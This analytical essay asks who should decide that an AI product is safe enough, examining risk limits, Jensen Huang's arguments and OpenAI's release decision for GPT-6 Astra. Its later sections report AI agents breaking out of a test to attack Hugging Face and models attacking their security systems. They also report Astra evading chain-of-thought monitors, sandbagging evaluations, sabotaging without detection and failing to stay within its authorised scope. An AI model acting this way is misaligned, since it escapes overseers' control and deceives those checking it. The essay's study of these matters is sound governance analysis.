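# Who should decide that an AI product is safe enough: developers, courts, regulators or the people at risk

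## What it means to call an AI product safe enough

An AI product is software built around a trained model, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, or the driving system of a robotaxi. Any of these can hurt people, and no amount of work can eliminate that risk, so before a release someone has to decide that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. At present, the developer, the company that builds the model or product, mostly makes that decision. People disagree about whether it should.

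The dispute became public in autumn 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI companies should test their models and release them once satisfied that they are safe, according to CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. He also said existing law on product liability and unauthorised entry is enough, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*.

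Others asked who had given companies that decision. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected to a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", replying that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Earlier that year, Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quoted the technology critic Tristan Harris asking "Did they ask us?" about the heads of the leading AI companies, who he said see a 20% chance that humanity gets wiped out and are willing to take the bet.

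Harris's complaint would stand even if the 20% figure were exactly right, because he objects to other people taking the bet. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, defended the industry on different grounds. He called Congress "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology to know its ins and outs, Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech* reported in September. Johnson's claim is about knowledge, and one can accept it entirely and still side with Austin, because knowing how often a machine fails does not settle what failure rate is acceptable.

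### Acceptable residual risk

Safety engineers in older industries use "safe" to mean that a product's risk is acceptable, not that it has no risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the procedure these industries broadly share. An organisation first writes down how much risk it will accept. It then identifies ways the system could cause harm, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with the level it set. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. If not, it may release the product.

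A decision to release an AI product is about its residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The risk before any safeguards is the inherent risk. A chatbot that can explain how to make a nerve agent has a high inherent risk, and its residual risk depends on how well the filters, account checks and monitoring hold up against people trying to get past them.

European law has the same structure. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, to reduce residual risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) highlights this wording. Article 9 gives no number, so somebody has to choose one or decide without one.

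### The risk estimate and the risk limit

Judging an AI product "safe enough" requires both a risk estimate and a risk limit. The estimate covers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The limit is the level of risk above which the product should not be released or used. The estimate is largely a question of fact, so two competent teams with the same evidence should reach similar results, and later events can show that both were wrong. Setting the limit is a value judgment, so correctly predicting how many people a product will harm does not show that the number is tolerable.

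Risk estimates for advanced AI are poor. Koessler and colleagues note that analysts have few past incidents to study, so they rely on modelling and expert opinion, and that every field struggles to estimate the risk of rare catastrophes. Researchers also understand little of why models fail. The relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that the risks of some AI technologies are so uncertain that nobody can calculate a probability at all. If that is true of a product, no expert can supply the estimate, and people must decide how to act without one, a question on which engineers have no special authority.

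The estimate is only "largely" factual because somebody has to choose which harms count, how direct the causal link must be, and what period to cover. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, a rule that counts only first-order effects would include an attack by a malicious user but leave out workers who lose their jobs to AI. A twelve-month window would fit the business calendar but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build.

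Whether a product counts as safe enough also depends on what it is compared with. Many developers now estimate marginal risk, the increase in risk over a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's. If each model adds only a little risk to the one before, every release can pass while total risk keeps rising.

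Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and British nuclear regulators also use numerical limits. But Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability that authorities would accept for an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The activities differed, and presumably so did their benefits, but the authorities could not have determined by measurement where in that range to set their limits.

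Even the way a risk limit changes with the number of deaths reflects a preference. The Dutch nuclear limit allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, one in 10 million for 100 deaths, and one in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths requires the accident to be a hundred times rarer. A regulator who cared only about the expected number of deaths would require it to be ten times rarer. The Dutch rule treats one large disaster as worse than many small accidents with the same total deaths, which is a defensible value judgment.

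One could derive the limit from a product's benefits, and maritime regulators have tried something similar. They took aviation as a model of well-managed risk, used company revenues to measure its benefit to society, calculated the benefit per death, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that the method would work for AI, since a scientific advance may be of great value to the world without ever appearing in the developer's revenue. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post on an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit, reports a related worry among participants that a precise probability can hide how much of the answer to "how safe is safe enough?" is a value judgement.

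### How much proof to demand

Any estimate of a product's risk may be wrong, so someone has to decide how to handle possible mistakes. They may withhold an acceptable product from people who would benefit from it, or release an unacceptable one that harms people. A statistician can calculate how often a testing regime would lead to each mistake, but which mistake is worse depends on what people value. Choosing a standard of proof therefore involves both statistics and values, and disputes that appear to be about the evidence are often about how much evidence to require.

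One cautious approach is to require a margin of safety, so that the estimate must fall well below the limit. Koessler and colleagues think the margin should be larger when the harm is more severe or harder to reverse. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for such a margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that people get around, and models that improve after assessment. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave the margin out.

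Who bears the burden of proof matters at least as much as the margin. When there is too little evidence to tell whether a product's risk is below the limit, a developer who must prove that it is has to delay the release, whereas if critics must prove that it is above, the developer can release sooner. Evidence about AI is thin, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the limit does.

### Capability thresholds as a stand-in

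In practice, few developers state a risk limit. Most published safety rules rely instead on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Koessler and colleagues distinguished the two in 2024, calling a risk limit a "risk threshold". A risk limit might forbid a model from raising the likelihood that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold might require the developer to add certain safeguards before release if the model can give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon.

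A threshold based on ability has the advantage that a developer can check it by testing what the model can do. To check a threshold based on risk, the developer would also need to know how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to it, and how well society would cope with their attempts. But ability is only a proxy for risk. A threshold based on ability alone doesn't account for how likely a harm is, so it can be too strict where other obstacles would stop an attacker, or too loose where there are none.

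Koessler and colleagues propose to connect the two by deriving the capability threshold from the risk limit. The first step is to set the limit. The second is to trace the paths by which a model's abilities could lead to harm, such as theft of the model or its use by a terrorist group to develop a weapon. The capability threshold is then the level of ability at which the risk along those paths would exceed the limit without added safeguards. Day-to-day decisions are based on the threshold, which is justified by the limit. Because the estimates are so unreliable, the paper recommends that limits inform decisions but not determine them.

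One objection to a fixed limit is that it gives a company a reason to produce a low risk estimate, and the methods are loose enough to make that easy. But a company with no limit can call any estimate acceptable after seeing it. This seems worse, since outsiders can at least challenge a written estimate. A company that releases a model without stating a limit still makes a value judgement, because it accepts some level of risk without saying what that level is.

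Two years later, capability thresholds were still the norm. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers had tied these thresholds to general harm scenarios, though mostly still without stating how likely those scenarios were. They also found that the thresholds work poorly for some harms, because testing what a system can do will not reveal discrimination or a loss of privacy that arises from how people use it. They describe early work on estimating risk directly, in which researchers have broken attack scenarios into steps, estimated how much AI help changes each step, and combined the results, so far for nine models of cyber risk. At the meeting described in the OECD post, several participants thought AI was too new and too general for aviation-style limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began discussing such limits.

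### A hundred harms a day

A risk estimate does little to settle whether a product is safe enough, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a chatbot, with all its safeguards working, causes one serious harm per 10 million conversations, and that 500 million people each have two conversations with it a day. That is a billion conversations a day, so the chatbot would cause about 100 serious harms daily.

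The risk to each user is tiny. Someone who talks to the chatbot twice a day for a year has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of serious harm, and almost nobody will know a victim. Across all users, the risk amounts to 100 serious harms a day, or 36,500 a year. Both descriptions follow from the same estimate, so a developer and a newspaper could choose different ones and both be accurate.

Existing limits do not give a single answer either. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. If the serious harms here were deaths, the risk from the chatbot would be about 70 times that limit. But regulators' limits on "societal risk" usually concern many deaths from a single event, so a hundred unconnected harms in a hundred different places would not count toward them.

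The standard of proof matters here too. To show with 95% confidence that serious harm occurs in no more than one in 10 million conversations, a developer would need about 30 million test conversations without a single case, and the tests would have to resemble real use. After release, the product would have that many conversations in about 43 minutes. Requiring this proof before release would come close to banning the product, but without it the product's safety would be tested on the public.

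The acceptable limit for the same hundred harms may depend on who suffers them. If the victims are users, such as people who followed bad advice about a medicine, they chose the product and benefit from it. Regulators sometimes accept a risk partly because people consented to it, and some also consider the risks people already take in everyday activities such as driving. All this supports a looser limit, provided that the users knew the risk and could have refused it. A child or a person in crisis may not have been able to refuse.

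Business customers have some ways to protect themselves from an unsafe AI product. A clinic that buys a chatbot to handle bookings could lose its records through it, but the clinic can ask for test results, write a guarantee into the contract, buy insurance or choose another supplier. How well these measures protect it depends on what it can find out before it signs.

Third parties are people exposed to a product's risk who did not make or buy it and do not use it. If the hundred victims are pensioners who lost their savings to messages that a fraudster wrote with the chatbot, they had no contract, no warning and no share in the benefit. Their loss is an external cost, a harm that those who cause it do not pay for, and the developer and its users may never feel it. Even if the convenience of 500 million users outweighs that loss, it is hard to see how it could count as the pensioners' consent.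 Some regulators already vary the limit according to who is exposed. American oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter limits where schools, hospitals and prisons are concerned. The first task in risk regulation, on the list that Fry takes from Black and Robert Baldwin, is defining who or what is at risk.

### The possible deciders

The developer can decide whether a product is safe enough by engineering judgement, the conclusion a trained practitioner reaches when tests, data and standards do not settle the matter. The decision can also be left to customers, who can refuse to buy, and courts, which can make the developer pay after a harm. A regulator can set a limit in advance and forbid whatever exceeds it. The affected public, meaning everyone who bears a product's risk whether or not they use it, can take part in setting the limit.

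A society can give the two steps to different parties. In American aviation, manufacturers do much of the analysis, while the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Outside evaluators are people or bodies independent of the developer who test a model or check the developer's safety claims. They can supply evidence to whichever party decides, but however good that evidence is, someone still has to judge whether a hundred harms a day is too many.

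## The argument for leaving the decision to the developer

Jensen Huang made the fullest recent case for trusting the developer in September 2026. On 15 September he told the audience at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, that the industry needs no new laws or regulations (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). On 23 September the New York Times released a long podcast interview in which the journalist Ezra Klein pressed him on the same view.

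Huang was disagreeing with people in his own industry. Earlier in the same Dreamforce keynote, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, had argued that the industry should slow down. He said that if a rival carmaker had a brake failure, a company that believed it had the best safety record should still review that record. Huang also used carmakers as an example in the Klein interview, but to argue that a company that knows its new car is unsafe can simply hold it back.

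Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

1. AI safety is an engineering problem, which developers solve by containing, aligning and verifying their systems.
2. The developer knows its product better than anyone else does.
3. The developer can always decline to release the product.
4. Civil and criminal liability already punish a developer that releases an unsafe one.
5. New rules would therefore add little.

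### Safety as an engineering problem

According to Origo's *Nem látja a világvégét a mesterséges intelligencia miatt az Nvidia vezére* (2026), Huang described AI, however complicated, as hardware and software that people made, not an alien mind, so the same people can keep it under control. In *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the Klein interview by 冷眸 (2026), his reasoning is that an agent is a program that plans how to reach an objective, and that many agents working together resemble the distributed computing that engineers have handled for decades. Programmers talked of "spawning" and "killing" processes long before anyone built an agent, and nobody took those words to mean that a process was a person.

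In the interview, Huang saw two engineering faults in the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). One was poor containment, because testers have to isolate agents from the outside world. The other was poor alignment. By alignment he meant telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. An agent will look for the most direct route to its reward, so a carelessly written objective can lead it to take a harmful shortcut. The remedy is the ordinary engineering practice of finding the root cause, fixing it, and changing the process so that the fault doesn't recur.

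Klein asked what a company should do if it does not know how to align its system, and Huang replied that it should not ship the product. But as Klein pointed out, OpenAI had not shipped anything, and the agents got out during a test. This is a serious problem for an argument about releases, because the harm came before anyone had to decide whether to release. Huang answered that the developer must also keep its experiments contained. That repairs the argument, but it also gives the developer more to decide. Each time it runs a capable model with access to tools, it accepts some risk on behalf of outsiders, who have no product to refuse.

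### Nvidia's 80% and the AI labs' 80%

Huang offered his own company as the model. Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, which means checking that a design works as intended, and 20% into the design itself. Most AI labs, he estimated, put 80% into making their models more capable. He blamed this on their history more than on their engineers, whom he called excellent. For over a decade the labs had to find out how to make AI useful at all, and only recently have they become makers of products with large numbers of users. He expects the proportions to flip, and said that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. (If evaluation now takes at most the remaining 20% and rises to 80%, that gives only a fourfold increase, so a tenfold one would also need total computing power to grow about two and a half times.)

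These are a chief executive's round numbers, given in conversation, and they don't measure quite the same thing. What a lab doesn't spend on capability may go to many things besides verification. Heavy checking is also more worthwhile for chips than for chatbots. A flaw in a finished chip is very expensive to correct, whereas a developer can change a chatbot overnight, so Nvidia would have reason to verify thoroughly even if it cared only about its own costs. Still, a firm can evidently spend most of its effort checking its work and prosper, since Nvidia is the most valuable listed company in the world.

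But the comparison counts against today's labs because, by Huang's own estimate, they divide their effort in nearly the reverse of the way he recommends. Someone who accepts his figures has little reason to trust AI developers until they reverse that division.

### What the developer knows

The argument that developers know more about their products than anyone else does not depend on Huang, and it is probably the best one on this side. A developer has the training data, the internal test results, records of how customers use its products, and models that nobody outside the company has seen. An outsider who wants to overrule the developer has much less information and often has to rely on the company to learn what to ask. A regulator in that position can easily forbid a harmless product, or approve a dangerous one because the application was well written.

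Rules also go out of date quickly, whereas a developer that discovers a new kind of failure can change its tests the same week. Huang said at Dreamforce that open models, whose files anyone can download, modify and run, had risen from around 30% of use at the start of 2025 to about 70%, according to ETV Bharat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"* (2026). In the Klein interview he described a similar reversal within 2026 alone. The two accounts differ on the timing, and both are his own estimates. If either is roughly right, a rule that required developers to monitor use on their own servers would have gone from covering most AI use to missing most of it before many legislatures could amend it.

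This is a good objection to detailed rules about methods. It has less force against a rule that sets the result, such as a maximum rate for some harm, and lets the developer work out how to achieve it, because such a limit need not change when the technology does.

The spread of open models also makes it harder to say which company knows the product best. Salesforce built Koa, a model for managing customer relationships, by adapting an Nvidia model. UChicago Medicine, a hospital group, was due to be one of the first organisations to try it. Nvidia knows how it trained the original model, Salesforce knows what it changed, and the hospital group knows which of its staff and patients would suffer from a mistake. A risk estimate needs all of this, as well as the information governments hold about attackers.

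For the most extreme risks, the developer's advantage is smaller still. Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who puts the chance that AI destroys society at about 10%. Huang called the figure irresponsible and said it had no scientific basis. He recalled that Hinton had once advised against training new radiologists, a forecast that turned out badly. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted in TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*. That seems fair, since Hinton's number is a personal judgement. But an engineer's confidence that the risk is negligible is also a personal judgement unless tests or data support it, and very little such evidence exists for a catastrophe without precedent.

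### The power to refuse, and the cost of being wrong

A developer that doubts its product can hold it back. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, rejected the idea that competition forces AI labs to release products, although more than 1,300 lab employees had signed a letter about that pressure. "These are companies with agency," he said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. Business Today quoted him as saying at Dreamforce that a company should not release a product if it is not confident in the product's function, capability or safety, and that a company that feels it is losing control should pause, fix the problem and carry on. He called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

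Huang's rule is sensible, but it leaves each developer to choose how confident it has to be. A developer that is 90% sure a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon might call itself confident, and so might one that is 99.99% sure, but the first accepts a thousand times the second's chance of being wrong.

Huang wants developers to remain liable for their decisions about safety, so that a company that ships an unsafe product faces civil and perhaps criminal penalties. Amodei had asked for a waiver from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that developers could work together on safety. Huang objected that people who ask for regulation should not also ask for relief from existing regulation, CNA reported. His position is more consistent than a general dislike of rules, because he would let developers decide but keep them fully exposed to the consequences.

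He also said at Dreamforce that "market forces are already there". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been more specific about how they might work, saying that trust and alignment are becoming the capabilities that set one model apart from another, and that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. For example, a business would not give an agent that ignores instructions access to its accounts or code. It would buy from a developer whose agents follow instructions, and other developers would improve their own to win back customers. This seems more plausible for agents than for chatbots, because a misbehaving agent quickly costs its owner money.

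The market can work this way only if buyers can tell a trustworthy model from one that just looks trustworthy. Zuckerberg himself may doubt that they can. On the day of Huang's speech, he said that labs should rely on independent experts to check their models' safety, according to the Russian business outlet Инк.

Even a well-informed buyer pays for a model that is aligned with the buyer. A fraudster also wants an agent that follows instructions faithfully, and would pay more for it. The market does little for third parties either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in a test unrelated to selling it a product, so Hugging Face could not have protected itself by refusing to buy.

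### The limits Huang accepts

Huang's position is less absolute than his slogans. He told Klein that if a lab says it cannot contain its experiments and its models will get out and damage the world, "we have to shut the labs down", because the harm to humanity would be too great. He guaranteed that Nvidia would close itself if it ever lost control in that way. He also supports outside safety auditors, and compared them to the independent auditors who examine companies' finances.

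Huang does not oppose regulation in principle either. He said that robotaxis already have to meet many rules and that the American road safety agency should add any that are missing. He went a little further in a written statement for a congressional hearing in December 2026, which said that both open and closed models should come with "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps*. It is not clear who he thinks should decide what counts as rigorous or appropriate.

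These concessions narrow the dispute considerably. Huang accepts public rules for a particular product that contains AI, but resists a separate set of rules for AI in general. A robotaxi has a regulator because cars have one. A general-purpose model may both write code and answer medical questions, and no existing agency is responsible for everything it does. His approach would leave the risks that no agency covers to the developer, subject to later court rulings.

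### Nvidia's interest in the outcome

Nvidia sells the chips on which developers train and run their models, so a slower race would probably mean fewer sales. It also publishes its own models, and in September it bought Hugging Face for about $13 billion. Origo observes that these interests make Huang's view easier to understand but don't refute it, which seems right. His opponents have interests too. Tom's Hardware suspects that the labs asking for regulation want to be the first to take part when governments write it.

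Washington has since become more suspicious of Nvidia's motives. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, speaking about chips reaching China, accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even if she was right, that would not make any of his premises about AI safety false.

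Anyone can examine those premises, so it matters little who put them forward. But when a release decision rests on engineering judgement that outsiders cannot retrace, they have to decide how far to trust the person who made it, and that depends partly on what that person stood to gain.

### From estimating the risk to setting the limit

Most of the argument supports only letting the developer estimate the risk. The clearest example is the developer's superior knowledge, which helps it predict how many people its chatbot will harm but not decide how much harm is acceptable.

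Treating safety as an engineering problem still leaves open who should set the requirement that engineers verify a system against. A containment requirement might state how often an agent may escape from a test environment, but no test can determine what that limit should be. Alignment, as Huang defines it, also involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide which ways of reaching an objective are off limits. Breaking into a stranger's servers is easy to rule out, but it is harder to decide how far a sales agent may play on a customer's fears, and a skilled engineer has no more authority on that question than the customer.

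A developer can enforce a safety limit by withholding its product, but anyone could set that limit. Carmakers can hold back an unsafe car, for example, yet regulators still set standards for brakes. The developer of an open model can withhold it only before release, because it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Tom's Hardware notes that anyone can download versions of leading Chinese open models from Hugging Face with the safeguards removed.

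Liability is the only one of Huang's premises that could support letting the developer set the limit. A developer that had to pay in full for every harm it caused, including harm to strangers, would have a reason to release a product only when the gains exceeded the damage. Its limit might then come close to one that took everybody into account. But this works only if victims can trace the harm to the developer, the developer can afford to pay, and money is an adequate remedy. Courts would also decide what the developer owed, so their limit would influence the one it set. Huang does not rely on liability alone for the worst case. He calls the potential liability "incredible" and concludes that a lab that cannot contain its experiments must close. That is a rough risk limit, and the "we" who must shut the labs down presumably includes people outside them.

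Competition could also support leaving the decision to the developer, but only for risks that buyers both understand and bear themselves. For those risks, a developer that set a poor limit on risk would lose customers to one that set a better limit.

A defender of the developer could also argue that the people who built a product know what a stricter limit would take away, such as a feature that doctors rely on. Outsiders who don't know this may choose a limit that does more harm than good. This is a good reason to hear from developers before setting a limit, but a weaker reason to let them set it alone, since they can explain the losses to whoever sets it. A more practical argument is that where no public limit exists, the developer may be the only party able to choose one on the day of release, so it holds the decision by default.

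Huang himself separates the estimate from the limit when he talks about data centres. He told Klein that they use water very efficiently, but if people do not want one in their town, "then so be it". He may well think they have the facts wrong, but he accepts their refusal. Later, defending AI as the way to a sustainable future, he compared it to surgery, which has to hurt the patient to save him. A surgeon knows far more than the patient about what the operation involves and how often it goes wrong, so the surgeon explains the risk, but the patient decides whether to go ahead.

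## How AI developers decide on a release today

The leading AI companies estimate the risk of their own models and decide whether to accept that risk. Since 2024, twelve companies have published safety frameworks, their own rules for testing dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's is useful to follow in detail because in 2026 the company applied it to a model that reached the top danger level, and published much of its reasoning.

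### From a list of risks to a decision

OpenAI first chooses which risks to count. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means thousands of people killed or gravely hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it, people could not have done the same damage with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three capabilities that qualify are helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

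This choice excludes some harms before anyone runs a test. The imaginary chatbot that causes a hundred unconnected harms a day would probably fall outside the framework, because fraud and bad medical advice existed long before 2021. OpenAI handles such harms through other policies. In 2025 it also removed persuasion from the list, arguing that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the remedy lay with society. The previous version of the framework had included a Critical level for a model persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society has to respond too, but not that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

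For each tracked risk, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, so it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days", flaws that a program's makers don't know about, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

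Next, staff run automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. They test a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best available tools, since a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because someone may later find a way to get more out of it. If the results are unclear, the company can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

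The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which decides whether the model has reached a threshold. In addition to the test scores, the group considers how good the tests were and any other evidence it has.

If the model has reached a threshold, the group receives a second report, on safeguards. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, what would prevent each, how well those measures work, and what risk would remain. The company can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, or giving access only to people the company trusts. In case the model acts harmfully by itself, the company can train it to respect limits, watch what it does, and restrict what it can access. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further, or strengthening the safeguards.

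OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. He also appoints the advisory group's members and its chair, for one-year terms, and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decision, and the board can reverse it, but the 2025 framework gives no one outside OpenAI the power to overrule him. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the framework did not name the advisory group's members, Altman had left the board committee, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become the committee's chair.

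OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not state what probability of harm is acceptable. It defines how serious a harm must be to count as severe, but the test for release is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it does not specify how much is sufficient. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the company's advisory group as recommending whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". The group and the chief executive therefore estimate the risk and choose the acceptable limit in the same decision.

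OpenAI then publishes its findings in a system card, a report that accompanies a model and describes its tests, weaknesses and safeguards. The company may leave out details to protect safety or its intellectual property.

### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. The company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion only the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and promised to involve government agencies and selected safety organisations in testing.

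The tests that followed show how much judgement goes into a capability finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and broke in with that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

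In another set of tests, OpenAI's own experts supervised Astra but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours it broke out of a widely used browser, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

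Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra too. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Since the Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", someone could have argued from these results that Astra fell short of it. OpenAI took the more cautious view and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, the first of its models to reach that level.

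The biological tests involved similar choices. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the expert score of 80% that OpenAI used as a warning level. But Astra had refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%. OpenAI relied on the higher figure and treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

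For several newer biological tests, nobody knew what score should cause concern. The company chose provisional levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, who helped estimate the risk but did not help set the limit.

### What OpenAI decided about Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Part of the evidence was a misuse test in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve attempts got past the model's own refusals, leaving OpenAI's other filters and its monitoring to catch them.

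OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules on its own. It gave the model the hardest tasks from the kind of evaluation that had led to the attack on Hugging Face, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. But six days after the release, OpenAI cautioned in an addition to the system card that observing no failures does not prove a model is reliable everywhere. One reason is that a model may notice it is being tested.

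One result counted against the release. Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which OpenAI reads as part of its monitoring. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, responds that these findings came largely from tests in which the company had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

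That reply may well be correct as an estimate of the risk. But OpenAI gave no figure in either the announcement or the overview for the chance that Astra would cause severe harm, or for the highest chance it would have accepted. A reader who thinks the monitoring is too weak cannot tell whether OpenAI estimated the risk differently or was willing to accept more of it.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a restricted group of organisations first, on 3 September, and paying customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers had the most advanced cyber functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded this limit would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their own systems.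 The restriction therefore moved some risk from possible victims of attacks using Astra to organisations that could have used it to defend themselves.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. The 2025 framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a "Critical standard". The framework lists required security practices only for the High level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

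OpenAI set new requirements as it went along. On 18 August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Some work on Astra continued throughout the month under the stricter controls. This complied with the rule if those controls met a Critical standard, but outsiders had no earlier published standard to compare them with.

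### Two models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI did not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October as planned. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In September, Reuters had relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

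The November post also described a broader procedure, in which a model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it goes to customers. These reviews cover the period before release, when the Hugging Face attack happened. The company has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. But the post says only that the advisory group "may" review the decisions, whereas the 2025 framework gave the group a part in every release it covered. The wording may be looser simply because there are now more decisions, and a committee could hardly examine them all.

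Anthropic had shown similar restraint in spring 2026, when it restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to chosen partners. A restricted release reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but it also makes the developer responsible for choosing who benefits. A company that is not a partner may face attackers with comparable tools before it has any of its own.

### Marginal risk

Astra's safety case relies heavily on comparisons with Sol, the company's previous model. Astra refuses more, breaks fewer rules and resists manipulation better. These claims about marginal risk are informative, but they do not show that Astra is less dangerous overall, because Astra is also much better at hacking. Someone who gets past its refusals gets more help than Sol could have given them.

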